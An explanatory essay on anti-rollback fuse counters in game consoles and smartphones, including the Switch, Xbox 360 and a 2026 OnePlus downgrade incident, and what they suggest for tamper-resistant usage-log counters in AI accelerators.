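# Anti-rollback fuses in game consoles and smartphones, and what their record predicts for usage-log counters in AI accelerators

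## Firmware rollback, fuses and the owner as adversary

Anti-rollback fuses are one-way switches inside a processor. Each fuse starts as a 0. An electrical pulse can "burn" it, changing it to a 1, and nothing in the device can change it back. Makers of game consoles and smartphones use rows of these fuses to record which versions of the firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device) are too old to run. This stops everyone, including the device's owner, from going back to a version with a known security hole. Going back to an earlier version or stored state is called a rollback, or usually a downgrade in the case of firmware.

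Researchers in AI governance have proposed a related use for fuses. An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs large models, could keep a log of its work, and a fuse-based counter could show whether the stored log is the latest version or an old copy put back in its place. Whoever holds the chip would have the most to gain from defeating that counter. Console makers have faced the same problem from a great many owners for about twenty years.

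### What a signature leaves unchecked

Modern devices refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The manufacturer uses a private key to compute a signature from the firmware and attaches it. The device uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly this firmware, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. A successful check confirms who made the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but the manufacturer may no longer want the device to run it.

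Suppose that version 5 contains a flaw that gives an attacker full control, and that version 6 repairs it. The manufacturer's signature on version 5 is still valid, so an attacker can copy that version back into the device's memory and pass the signature check without forging anything. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which documents the chip maker's own rollback counter, explains that the counter is needed because obsolete firmware still carries credentials that secure boot will accept. Prado writes in *Breaking the console* that weak rollback protection on the Xbox 360 let attackers start an old, vulnerable kernel (the core of the operating system) in this way.

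Rollback can also make an attacker's temporary control of a device permanent. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who would lose control of a phone at the next restart. The attacker installs an older version of Android, restarts into it, and exploits a vulnerability in that version to install something that survives later restarts.

The manufacturer can't easily withdraw the old signature. It could retire the signing key, but the matching public key may be stored in read-only memory, and every good version signed with the retired key would stop working too.

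### The boot chain and the version floor

A processor checks its software in stages. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone's main processor first runs the boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon at the factory that no update can replace. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the signed bootloader, iBoot, which then verifies and runs the kernel. Nothing verifies the boot ROM itself, so every later check depends on it being correct.

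The version floor, the oldest firmware version the device will still accept, adds one comparison to this chain. In NVIDIA's scheme, each piece of firmware carries a version number, which the device compares with a number stored in its fuses. If the firmware's number is lower, start-up stops and the device falls back to recovery or to an alternate copy of its firmware. Otherwise start-up continues, and if the firmware's number is higher, NVIDIA recommends raising the value in the fuses. The firmware's number is in the signed part of its header because otherwise an attacker could relabel version 5 as version 6.

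Rollback protection depends partly on which code checks the version number. NVIDIA distinguishes a check by the loader, made before the loaded code runs, from a check that the loaded code performs on itself. The boot ROM checks the first bootloader, that bootloader checks several later pieces, and most of NVIDIA's own pieces also check themselves. A self-check looks weaker because outdated code is already running when it makes the comparison, which is too late if the code's flaw takes effect first. The Nintendo Switch makes its comparison in the first bootloader. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a wiki that documents the console's internals, lists one expected burnt fuse for system version 1.0.0 and 22 for version 21.0.0.

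The floor does not have to match the newest release. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a release numbered 10 can set the floor at 7, leaving versions 7 to 9 usable in case the new one has faults. The specification is relevant here because it belongs to Caliptra, an open design for the security core of a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have agreed to integrate Caliptra, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying limits on AI training.

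### Counting with bits that nobody can clear

The floor has to be stored where the attacker cannot rewrite it. External flash memory is unsuitable because anyone who opens the device can copy the contents and write them back later. Fuses are inside the processor. *Very, very, very frequently asked questions*, by ReSwitched, a group that worked on opening up the Switch, addresses whether someone could bridge the burnt fuses with tweezers, solder a wire across them or fit new ones. It says nobody could realistically reach the fuses and still have a working chip afterwards. The group saw two remaining ways around the check. An attacker could run their own code before the bootloader reads the fuses, or disrupt the check with a glitch, a brief, deliberate disturbance of a chip's voltage, clock or reset line that makes it compute incorrectly.

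MITRE, which catalogues weaknesses in hardware and software, is a little less categorical, allowing that someone with full physical access and specialised, expensive equipment might return a burnt fuse to 0. Its main warning is that burning a fuse takes only cheap hardware, so a design in which a burnt fuse turns protection off is an easy target. Version counters avoid this problem because an owner who burns extra fuses only raises the minimum firmware version the device will accept. However, the Caliptra specification keeps one fuse, for compatibility, that disables rollback protection when burnt. CHIPS Alliance says that factories must never set it on production devices and that the boot ROM should add checks to enforce this.

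One-way bits make ordinary binary counting impossible, as a count from 0 to 4 is enough to show.

| Count | Unary, four fuses | Binary, three bits | What the binary step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 000 | |
| 1 | 0001 | 001 | burn one |
| 2 | 0011 | 010 | burn one, clear one |
| 3 | 0111 | 011 | burn one |
| 4 | 1111 | 100 | burn one, clear two |

A binary counter fails at the second step, because going from 1 to 2 means clearing a bit, which a burnt fuse does not allow. Designers therefore count in unary, burning one fuse per step and taking the number of burnt fuses as the count. Engineers also call this a thermometer code, because the row fills up from one end. No other code allows more steps, since each step has to burn at least one new fuse, so *n* fuses give at most *n* steps.

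NVIDIA's chips add two numbers together to get the minimum version allowed for their first bootloader. The factory programs one of them as an absolute value, so it can be stored in binary, and seven fuses can reach 127. The device itself raises the other over the years, using one fuse per step, so 32 fuses reach only 32. Trusted Firmware, a project that writes open security software for Arm processors, says a ten-bit fuse counter needs 1,024 bits of storage and concludes that fuse counters need practical limits on how high they go.

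Microchip's *Overview* of the fuse controller in its PIC32CX-BZ3 microcontrollers lists an anti-rollback counter, and Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* gives its size as 255 fuses, which the hardware converts into an eight-bit number. (Another edition of the data sheet gives 256, but an eight-bit number stops at 255.) The device starts only firmware whose major revision number is at least equal to the counter. If six fuses are burnt and revision 7 repairs a flaw in revision 6, the device will start either revision until the new firmware burns the seventh fuse. The counter then reads 7, and the device rejects revision 6 even though its signature is valid. The remaining 248 fuses would last twenty years if the manufacturer raised the minimum revision by one every month, but a log counter that advanced every hour would use them up in under eleven days.

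Actual designs get fewer steps out of their fuses than this arithmetic suggests. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing every bit three times and treating it as burnt if any copy reads 1, because fuses are far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1 unprompted. With three fuses per bit, 32 fuses give ten steps. The design tolerates a power cut during a burn, because a partial burn can never lower the count and the next start-up finishes the job. If the manufacturer raises the floor too far by mistake, it cannot be lowered, and the only fix is a new release numbered high enough to be accepted. When the fuses run out, the device still enforces the highest floor it reached but cannot block any further versions. PSA Certified, a security certification scheme for chips, therefore advises makers to include enough bits for all the updates they expect.

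### The owner as the adversary

Much of the writing on rollback assumes that the attacker is someone other than the owner. Apple describes downgrading as a way to steal user data. The threat model in the Caliptra specification covers an attacker who controls the path firmware takes to the chip. In both cases, the fuse or equivalent mechanism protects the person or company that has the device.

A console maker has to treat the owner, meaning whoever physically holds the device, as an adversary of the party that set its rules. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explained that Microsoft therefore designed the Xbox One so that the processor did not trust anything it read from flash memory, the hard disk or even its own working memory. Chen said that people who wanted to run pirated games had broken every earlier console, but he thought the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had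 ended that pattern, after almost six years on sale without a break that allowed piracy or cheating. That no longer holds for the Xbox One. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relays an account of an attack that used two precisely timed voltage glitches to exploit a flaw in its boot ROM that no update can fix.

Owners can work on a device for as long as they like. They can open it, probe its memory and power lines, cut the power at a critical moment, and repeat failed attempts. If they destroy a unit, they can buy another. Once someone finds an attack, others can often buy it as a modchip, a small added circuit that repeats the attack at every start-up. According to Prado, dozens of modchip designs for the first PlayStation appeared within a year of its launch. Owners can also refuse updates, and a fuse that burns only when a newer firmware version starts up gives no protection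 if they do. ReSwitched told early Switch owners that "lower is better" when choosing firmware and pleaded with them not to update.

The vendor's technical defenses against this are the original design, updates and its own servers. The design is final once the chip leaves the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that hardware flaws typically cannot be repaired after manufacture, and that for AI chips the alternative could be to replace millions of expensive parts. Updates can repair firmware, but only if the owner installs them. Servers give the vendor some control after the sale. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that the company can stop signing an older operating system, after which its phones will not install it, and Prado notes that owners who break the protection of a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's online network. This works on owners who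 need something from the server, but largely fails against those content to stay offline with the software they already have.

### Usage logs in AI accelerators

An accelerator's usage log, kept by the chip's own security hardware, records how much computation the chip has done and, in some designs, where its data came from. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would require every such chip to log traces of its use in a form that an outside verifier can trust. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts arithmetic operations and adds entries for data received from other accelerators, which comes to roughly 30 MB for a million sources. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) needs less. A signed licence grants the chip an allowance of clock cycles, and the chip halts when it has used them up.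 An owner could have good reason to restore an older copy of any of these records. If the allowance stands at the equivalent of 900 hours, and the owner saves a copy, runs the chip for 800 hours and writes the copy back, the chip has 900 hours again. With a log of past work, restoring last month's copy erases the record of this month's training run. Checking the old copy's authenticity does not prevent this, because the copy is authentic, just as old firmware is.

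A thirty-megabyte log will not fit into fuses, so it has to go into ordinary memory. The fuses hold only a log counter, which can't be turned back and shows whether the stored log is the latest one or an older copy put back. Trusted Firmware has worked out this mechanism for stored keys and credentials on small Arm processors. Whenever the stored data change, the chip advances the counter and computes an authentication tag from the new count and a table that covers the data. The tag is a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can produce. At the next start-up, the chip recalculates the tag using the current count. A restored copy carries a tag made with a lower count, so the two tags do not match.

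This scheme has a gap because the chip writes the data and advances the counter in separate steps, and the owner can cut the power between them. Trusted Firmware's design uses three counters, advancing one before the write and two after it, so that the chip can recover from an accidental power cut without accepting an old copy of the data from someone who cut the power deliberately.

A version floor accepts any firmware numbered at or above the fuse count, while a log counter accepts only a log whose number matches the count exactly, so the counter must advance every time the log is updated. The log counter also depends on the version floor, because an owner who can load old, flawed firmware may be able to use the flaw to write a false log with a correct tag and a current count, which the fuse check would not detect.

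One-way usage counters for accelerators are still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using them to count operations performed and licences used. It names flash memory as the likely place to store the count and says only that fuses burned in sequence may be worth exploring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls counting operations in hardware the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

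Whether a fuse-backed log counter would hold against the chip's owner probably depends less on the fuse than on the system around it. The rule that decides when a fuse burns has to cover every event that matters. To keep the count accurate, the system must prevent the owner from blocking a burn, forging the number that the chip compares with the fuses, or swapping in another chip with a more favorable history. The code that reads the fuses must have no flaw that lets the owner's own program run first, and the check must withstand a glitch attack. If any of these protections fails, an outside observer needs a way to notice, such as attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its state with a key held in its hardware and a remote party verifies it. The counter's strength also depends on how much money and time the first break takes, and how much each repetition takes.

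## What to count and when to burn: Nintendo Switch and Xbox 360

The Nintendo Switch and Xbox 360 both use fuses as firmware counters. On the Switch, the number of burnt fuses depends only on the newest firmware version the console has run. The Xbox 360's main counter goes up each time the console installs an update, so two consoles on the same version can have different counts. A log counter in an accelerator would be closer to the Xbox 360's, because every chip has its own history of use.

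### Equal, too many or too few

The Switch's processor, an NVIDIA Tegra, has several groups of 32 fuses for the device maker to use as it likes. Switchbrew identifies two of them, ODM6 and ODM7, as the anti-downgrade fuses. A 2019 revision of Switchbrew's page adds that each group has a redundant copy and that every burn must write the same value to both, so each step of the counter takes two physical fuses. The chip also keeps the fuse values in registers, where the first bootloader reads the count. Another register controls whether software can write to these values. Without that control, an attacker could change the count in the register without changing the fuses.

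Each firmware version's first bootloader compares the number of burnt fuses with the count expected for that version. If the two are equal, the console starts normally. If more fuses are burnt than expected, the console must have run newer firmware before, and the bootloader panics, deliberately halting the console.

If fewer fuses are burnt than expected, the firmware is newer than anything the console has run. The bootloader then turns on fuse programming, burns the missing fuses and turns programming off. It writes a marker to a register and forces a reset with a watchdog timer, a hardware timer that can restart the chip. On the next start, the bootloader checks the fuses again. If the marker is present, it continues only if the count now matches, and otherwise it panics.

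The second check protects against a failed burn. Without it, an owner who stopped the fuse from burning could run the new firmware, keep the old fuse count and return to the older firmware at any time. Xbox 360 owners blocked burns by removing a resistor from the console.

Sources disagree about what happens when a Switch has too few burnt fuses. sthetix's *FuseCheck*, a tool that compares the console's fuse count with its installed firmware, lists this as a critical error that leaves official firmware with a black screen. According to *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, a popular account, the console burns the missing fuses and carries on. Switchbrew's documentation supports the second version but adds that the console resets after burning them. This version is also more plausible, because a console always has too few burnt fuses the first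 time it starts a release with a higher count. Under the rule in *FuseCheck*, an ordinary update would leave it unable to start. The black screen would make sense only if the burn had failed and the console panicked at the second check.

This rule does not appear to have changed between firmware versions. An early revision of *Package1*, Switchbrew's page on the first bootloader, describes burning fuses and then forcing a reset, as do an older revision of Switchbrew's fuse page and the current one. The fuse page usually notes when behaviour changed with a particular version, such as a setting that the console stopped using at start-up from version 4.0.0. It has no such note on the anti-downgrade rule.

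### A console with 11 burnt fuses

Suppose a console has 11 burnt fuses, the count for versions 9.0.0 and 9.0.1. Its owner learns of a flaw in version 8.1.0 and copies that version into the console's flash memory. Nintendo's signature on 8.1.0 is still valid, so the boot ROM accepts its first bootloader and runs it. The bootloader then finds 11 burnt fuses, more than the 10 it expects, and panics.

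If the owner installs 9.1.0 instead, which expects 12 burnt fuses, the bootloader burns a twelfth fuse and resets the console. Version 9.1.0 then starts, and 9.0.1 will never start normally on that console again. Going straight from 9.0.1 to 21.0.0 would burn eleven fuses at once.

In the failed downgrade, the check that blocked version 8.1.0 was in 8.1.0's own bootloader. NVIDIA's documentation distinguishes this kind of self-check from a check by the previous stage. Nintendo wrote that bootloader before 9.0.0 existed, but the check works without information about later versions, because any burnt fuse beyond the number set for 8.1.0 shows that a later version has run. The weakness is that Nintendo cannot fix the check in a release that is already out, so a bug in it would remain in every signed copy of 8.1.0.

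The check also protects only the normal start-up path. A flaw in the boot ROM of early consoles let owners run their own code before the first bootloader and skip the comparison, so sthetix lists custom firmware as working on consoles with either too many or too few burnt fuses.

### The count from version 1.0.0 to 22.0.0

The table shows a selection of the counts that Switchbrew gives for retail consoles.

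| System version | Burnt fuses expected |
|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 2.0.0 to 2.3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 |
| 3.0.1 to 3.0.2 | 4 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 |
| 9.0.0 to 9.0.1 | 11 |
| 9.1.0 to 9.2.0 | 12 |
| 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 | 19 |
| 20.0.0 to 20.5.0 | 21 |
| 21.0.0 to 21.1.0 | 22 |
| 22.0.0 | raised, probably to 23 |

Switchbrew's *22.0.0* records that the release of March 17, 2026 updated the anti-downgrade fuses, but gives no number. The figure of 23 assumes that Nintendo raised the count by one, as it usually does. The next two releases probably didn't change the count. *22.1.0* lists four updated components, none of which is the package that contains the bootloaders, and *22.5.0* lists changes only to a later part of that package. Nintendo had reached version 23.0.1 by September 30, 2026, but the fuse count for that version is not documented.

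Development units, which Nintendo supplies to software makers, follow a separate count. They needed no burnt fuses before version 3.0.0 and have needed only one since, so their users can move freely between versions from 3.0.0 to 21.1.0. An owner who tried to get the same freedom by passing off a retail console as a development unit would usually fail, because the bootloader halts when more fuses are burnt than the version requires. A retail console on 21.0.0 has 22 burnt fuses, and the requirement for a development unit is one.

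### What is known about the Switch 2

Much less is public about the Switch 2. Nintendo released version 22.0.0 for it on the same day as for the first Switch, according to Switchbrew's *Switch 2* release notes, but there appears to be no published fuse-count table or description of its anti-downgrade check. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* (jpeisach, 2025) lists features that NVIDIA presented for its chips: protection against glitches, protected memory, keys stored in fuses, and monitors that halt the system when something goes wrong. The blogger infers that these apply to the Switch 2, but none of them shows when the console burns a fuse or what it does when the fuse count doesn't match.

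This gap is unsurprising, since outsiders learned the details of the first Switch's rule by hacking the console and reverse-engineering its bootloader. Until someone does the same to the Switch 2, we can't use its counter as evidence for or against any design.

### The Xbox 360's two counters

The Xbox 360's processor has 768 fuses. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page from a hobbyist wiki, divides them into twelve rows of 64. The factory burns the first two rows to mark the console as a retail or development machine and to close a debugging port. One row counts bootloader versions, four hold a secret key, and the last five form what Free60 calls the lockdown counter, which counts system updates.

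Microsoft rarely advanced the bootloader counter, burning a fuse in it only when an update replaced the second bootloader, which the console loads from flash memory. That bootloader contains the number that must match the fuses, and Microsoft signs the whole bootloader with its private key. If an owner edits the number, the signature becomes invalid and the console will not boot.

The lockdown counter has room for roughly 80 updates. Its five rows contain 320 fuses, so each update uses four. A later section of the boot software, stored in flash memory, contains a matching number. If that number differs from the fuse count, the console halts and shows the red lights that owners called the "red ring of death".

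If an owner saves the contents of flash memory when the counter stands at four, installs an update that raises the fuse count to five, and later writes the saved copy back, the console refuses to start because the copy still records four. A log counter needs the same requirement that the stored count exactly match the fuses.

Microsoft could not easily have signed this number as it signed the second bootloader. The lockdown counter records how many updates a console has installed, so a console that skipped some updates has a lower count than one on the same version that installed them all. A single signed number could not match both. Each console therefore has to write the number itself and protect it with its own secret.

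That secret is the per-console key, also called the CPU key. Free60 says each console burns it into the fuses the first time it starts, "presumably at random". The console uses the key to encrypt the keyvault, which stores other secrets, and parts of its boot software, including the section with the stored number. Copying that section from another console with a more convenient number doesn't work, because it is encrypted with the other console's key. Editing the number in place also requires the key.

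The arrangement fails if the owner learns the key. Microsoft's signature does not cover the section that contains the number, so someone with the key can decrypt it, change the number to match the fuses, and run an older system version. The key does not help against the bootloader counter, whose number Microsoft signed. Free60 gives this as the reason that hacked consoles updated to one of the 8000-series versions could not go back even when their owners had the key. (Xbox 360 owners also found a timing attack that let them forge the stored number without knowing the key.)

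| Counter | What adds a step | What protects the number it is compared with | Approximate room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | A release with a higher expected count | Nintendo's signature | 32 steps, perhaps 64 |
| Xbox 360 bootloader | An update that replaces the second bootloader | Microsoft's signature | 16 steps, at four fuses each |
| Xbox 360 lockdown | Each system update the console installs | A key unique to the console | 80 steps |

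A log counter in an accelerator would have the same weak point as the lockdown counter. The manufacturer cannot sign the number in advance, because it doesn't know how much each chip will be used, so a chip working offline has to authenticate its own log with its own key. If that key leaks, the owner can forge logs from then on, even after a firmware update closes the leak, because a key in fuses cannot be changed. The design therefore has to keep the key out of reach of almost all the software on the chip. The Switch's processor does this with a register that hides the secret-key fuses until the next reset, according to Switchbrew.

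### Every update, or only after a serious flaw

Free60 reports that Microsoft first intended to use the lockdown counter only for updates that fixed a critical vulnerability. Versions 4532 and 4548 had such a vulnerability in the hypervisor, the small program that supervises everything else on the console. Starting with the update to version 4598, Microsoft instead burned fuses at every system update.

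Burning fuses only for serious flaws saves fuses and lets owners go back from a faulty release. But the manufacturer has to recognise the flaw in time. If nobody knows of a serious flaw in version 5 when version 6 comes out, the manufacturer burns nothing, and a device running version 6 can still return to version 5 when someone finds the flaw a year later. The manufacturer then has to issue another release that raises the minimum version and hope that owners install it. If version 6 had routinely burned a fuse, every device that had started it would already be safe from this downgrade.

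Nintendo's practice is somewhere in between. The about 80 listed versions up to 21.1.0 share only 22 fuse counts. Five major releases (8.0.0, 12.0.0, 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 18.0.0) did not raise the count, while six smaller ones did, including 3.0.1 and 6.2.0. Versions 20.0.0 to 20.5.0 all have a count of 21, so the fuses do not stop an owner from switching among them. The first release with a new count is riskier for Nintendo because its bootloader burns the fuse before the rest of the new system has started. If that release is faulty, the console cannot return to a version with a lower count.

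Nintendo sometimes raised the required fuse count and introduced a new master key in the same update, as Switchbrew lists for versions 19.0.0 and 22.0.0. The master key is a secret from which the console derives the keys that decrypt its software. The fuses stop old firmware from starting normally. If an owner gets it to start anyway, it still can't decrypt newer software because it lacks the new master key.

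Nintendo can also set a minimum version without using fuses. Version 22.5.0 changed an anti-downgrade list in Loader, a part of the operating system that starts programs. Updating such a list uses up no fuses, so the manufacturer can change it as often as it likes, but the list depends on the firmware around it. If 22.0.0 and 22.5.0 expect the same number of fuses, as they seem to, the fuse check would let an owner reinstall all of 22.0.0, including its older list.

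A rule for when to burn fuses has to cover more events for usage logs than for firmware. An old firmware version with no known flaw is mostly harmless, so a console maker can leave some versions open to rollback. An old log is useful to a dishonest owner whenever it leaves out work that the newer one records. The owner can roll back anything the chip has logged since the last burn, so the time between burns limits how much computation the owner can hide.

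### How many fuses to reserve

HackerNoon's copy of the popular account gives the Switch's capacity as 32 firmware steps, the number of fuses in one group, but the real limit may be higher. sthetix's tool adds up the burnt fuses in two groups, ODM6 and ODM7, and its expected total for version 21.0.0 is 22. If each step burned a fuse in both groups, the total would be 44, so ODM6 is probably still empty. If it serves as an extension once ODM7 is full, there is room for 64 steps.

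Nintendo has used its fuses slowly. If the count is now 23, it has risen by 22 in the nine years since the console went on sale in March 2017, or about five steps every two years. At that rate, the nine fuses left in ODM7 would last until late 2029. Microsoft reserved more steps in one group of fuses than Nintendo did, which suited a policy of burning fuses at every update.

An accelerator that advanced its log counter once a day would use up the Xbox 360's 80 steps in less than three months. With one burn a month, the same fuses would last more than six years, but an owner could then erase up to a month of work from the log.

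### Refusing to start, or carrying on

Neither console will start if the count is wrong, so the owner can never use the device with its counter disabled. But the check can also lock out an owner who has done nothing wrong. sthetix says that, very rarely, a Switch has more burnt fuses than its installed firmware requires and will not start official firmware. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so such a console needs a firmware version with a higher expected count.

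NVIDIA's *bootloader ratcheting* describes a less strict approach in the company's own bootloader. The device maker first has to opt in by burning a separate fuse. Before raising the counter, the bootloader checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable for burning, it starts the device without burning and tries again at the next boot.

Postponing the burn when conditions are unsuitable makes sense for a manufacturer that wants to avoid damaged fuses and stranded customers. It is less suitable when the owner is the adversary, because the owner controls the power supply and cooling. By keeping conditions unsuitable, the owner could run new firmware indefinitely without raising the minimum version the device accepts. The Switch's forced reset and second check prevent this, but the console will not start if the burn keeps failing.

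Operators of large accelerator clusters would probably resist the Switch's approach, since a batch of chips with unreliable fuses could halt a costly training run. The softer approach would let a chip keep computing even though its log counter had stopped advancing. A compromise would be to let the chip keep running through a small number of failed burns before it shuts down, which would give an honest operator time to replace it. But the chip would have to store the number of failed burns, and if it used ordinary memory, the owner could roll that number back too.

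## A local fuse or the vendor's server: Android phones and iPhones

Phone makers block rollback in two main ways. Android phones store the minimum allowed version on the device, in fuses or protected storage, and check it without contacting a server. Apple controls which versions are acceptable through its own servers, and an iPhone needs their approval whenever someone installs an operating system. Designers of a usage log can similarly store the latest count on the chip or on an outside server.

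### Qualcomm's fuses

Qualcomm makes the main processor in many Android phones, and its chips have a fuse memory called QFPROM. Besides version numbers, it holds the keys that authenticate software, according to Qualcomm's *Set the QFPROM fuses*. Qualcomm's *Enable secure boot* explains that the device maker burns in a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the certificate behind its signatures. The maker also turns on signature checks and rollback protection, closes the debugging ports, and burns further fuses that restrict access to the fuse memory. The part that records firmware versions presumably has to stay writable so that the minimum allowed version can rise. Both documents cover Qualcomm's chips for embedded devices, but *Qualcomm's Chain of Trust*, by the alternative Android project LineageOS, describes the same kind of fuse memory in phones.

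Rollback protection has to be turned on with its own fuses. Qualcomm's *QFPROM fuses* lists one that turns on the check for boot software. If a manufacturer leaves it unburnt, the phone can check the software's signature but doesn't enforce a minimum version.

The maker sets the firmware's version number in the signing tool, according to Qualcomm's *Examples for secure boot configuration*, which covers a wireless chip. The boot ROM verifies the signed software, as Kannisto (2024) describes in *Secure Boot and Image Authentication*. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Oneplus phone update introduces hardware anti-rollback*, the boot ROM also compares the bootloader's version number with the fuses and rejects the bootloader if its number is lower. Once newer firmware has started successfully, its bootloader burns the additional fuses. The wiki takes this account from a single forum thread,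 but it is consistent with Qualcomm's documentation.

If the account is right, Qualcomm's boot ROM performs the rollback check before any of the bootloader's code runs, so a flaw in an old bootloader does not help the owner get past it. The Nintendo Switch's check is less secure in this respect because each bootloader performs it on itself.

Designers also have to choose when to burn the fuses. A patent application for Qualcomm by Karaginides, Guo and colleagues describes a device that starts a new image, monitors whether it runs properly, and burns the fuses only if it does. Otherwise the device goes back to the previous image. This protects customers from a faulty update but, as with NVIDIA's postponed burns, an owner could try to keep the old minimum version by making the new image fail its test every time.

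### Android's rollback index

Google's Android Verified Boot, which checks the operating system, also enforces a minimum version. The signed data describing the system contain a number called the rollback index. The phone stores the highest index it has accepted and won't start a system with a lower one. In Android's documentation, Google asks phone makers to keep the stored index in tamper-evident storage. In many phones this is a protected area of the flash memory that accepts a write only with a tag made using a secret key.

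Because this storage is rewritable, the index can go far higher than a row of fuses can count. It is a 64-bit number, and a maker can set it to the date of the latest security patch, expressed in seconds. But only the secret key and the software that guards it prevent someone from lowering the number, whereas a fuse stays burnt even if every key leaks.

The two floors also behave differently when an owner unlocks the bootloader, a setting on some phones that permits software the maker has not signed. Appuals' *How to Find Xiaomi Rollback Index and Avoid ARB Bricks* reports that unlocking turns off Verified Boot's rollback check but not Xiaomi's. Appuals is not an authoritative source, but a check in the boot ROM would plausibly stay on after unlocking, because the boot ROM runs before the bootloader can apply the owner's setting.

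Owners easily confuse the two numbers. In a forum thread called *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, someone asked whether /e/OS, an alternative Android system, was safe to install on a phone with a burnt rollback fuse. The first person to reply suggested comparing security patch dates. Those dates could help with Android's index, but they don't reliably indicate the bootloader's number. Another member answered the question by unpacking the /e/OS files and reading the bootloader's number, which was 1.

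A phone maker can announce in advance that it is raising the minimum software version, as Google did with its Pixel phones. The Android 13 update for the Pixel 6 series blocked a return to Android 12 to keep a vulnerable bootloader from running again. Google told owners about this directly, according to 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software*. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti Rollback Index on Pixel Devices* reports a second change affecting the series in May, apparently of 2025.

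Even with a warning, the Pixel update could leave a phone unable to start. Pixels keep two copies of their system software so that they can fall back on one if the other fails. Google told developers in its instructions that the update left the old bootloader in the second copy. If the first copy later failed, the phone would try the second and fail to start, because that bootloader was older than the minimum version allowed. Google therefore advised developers to install the new bootloader in both copies.

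Samsung uses fuses for two purposes that accounts of rollback often confuse. Its rollback-prevention fuses record the oldest bootloader a phone will accept. A separate fuse, the Knox warranty bit, records whether the phone has ever run unapproved software. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, burning it disables Samsung Pay and Secure Folder. The phone can still start afterwards, so this fuse permanently records one event without setting a minimum bootloader version.

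### OnePlus in January 2026

On January 18, 2026, OnePlus owners began reporting that they could not return to an earlier version of ColorOS, the company's Android system for China, after installing a new one. When one owner put ColorOS 15 back on a OnePlus 13, the phone no longer started normally and went into Qualcomm's emergency download mode, a last-resort repair mode. The next day, AdaUnlocked, a member of the XDA developer forum, warned that the update burned an anti-rollback fuse.

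Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) and DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* relay the following list. DroidWin later added the OnePlus 12 to it.

| Model | ColorOS build reported to burn the fuse |
|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 and 13T | 16.0.3.501 |
| OnePlus 15 | 16.0.3.503 |
| OnePlus Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro | 16.0.3.500 |
| OnePlus 12 | 16.0.3.500 |

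DroidWin also told owners to avoid updates on several phones and tablets from OPPO, which shares its code with OnePlus.

The evidence that phones stopped working comes from forum posts, chat logs and repair businesses, and nobody has published a count. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions one OnePlus 13 owner who needed a new motherboard. AdaUnlocked warned that unofficial repair tools would fail too. The owner who had gone back to ColorOS 15 found that one such tool had no working program for the phone.

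Consumer Rights Wiki gives the more convincing explanation of why unofficial tools could not revive these phones. In emergency mode, the phone accepts only a repair program signed by its maker, and that program also has a version number. The unofficial tools relied on signed programs from before the change, so the phone rejected them for the same reason it rejected the old firmware. DroidWin says instead that software cannot repair broken hardware, but a burnt fuse has not broken anything, and the phone would start if it had a bootloader with a high enough version number. OnePlus could presumably sign a new repair program and revive these phones without replacing any parts, though no source confirms that it did.

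OnePlus removed its official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13 and 12 around January 19 but gave no public explanation until it emailed a statement to Android Authority, which published it on January 27 in *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). The company said it had "temporarily paused the ability to downgrade" to strengthen security and would restore it in its next routine update. Owners who wanted to downgrade sooner could contact customer service. OnePlus confirmed that the pause also applied to OxygenOS, its system for other countries, which DroidWin had considered safe. It did not mention fuses or say whether it would repair phones for free. It referred to builds numbered 16.0.2.50x, while every report from owners concerned 16.0.3.50x.

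OnePlus has not said what security problem it was addressing. Android Authority mentions an unsubstantiated claim that thieves could wipe a stolen phone and sell it as a working one. OnePlus had a history of weak rollback protection. Aleph Security (2017) found that its phones accepted older signed updates, which let an attacker bring back flaws that OnePlus had already fixed. Aleph Security reported this in January 2017, and OnePlus had still not fixed it when the findings were published in May.

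### How a pause fits with a permanent fuse

No later update could lower the floor in phones that had already burned the fuse, and the evidence since January suggests that the floor stayed where it was. A European OnePlus 13 owner in the /e/OS thread found that 16.0.0.210 was the last build with a rollback number of 0, and that build 16.0.5.703, from April 2026, had a rollback number of 1. In *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a thread on another alternative Android system's forum, a user reports the same number for 16.0.7.201. These readings are better evidence than the January reports of dead phones because anyone with the update file can repeat them.

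OnePlus could still keep its promise by changing the downgrade packages. The fuse restricts which bootloader a phone can run, not which version of Android, so a phone with a burnt fuse would accept a package that combined Android 15 with a bootloader numbered 1. DroidWin's list of builds to avoid includes an Android 15 release, 15.0.0.862, which fits this explanation. If that build burns the fuse, as the warning implies, its bootloader must carry the higher number, and phones with a burnt fuse could run it. DroidWin reports that OnePlus started releasing downgrade packages again, but not whether anyone had tested them on such a phone.

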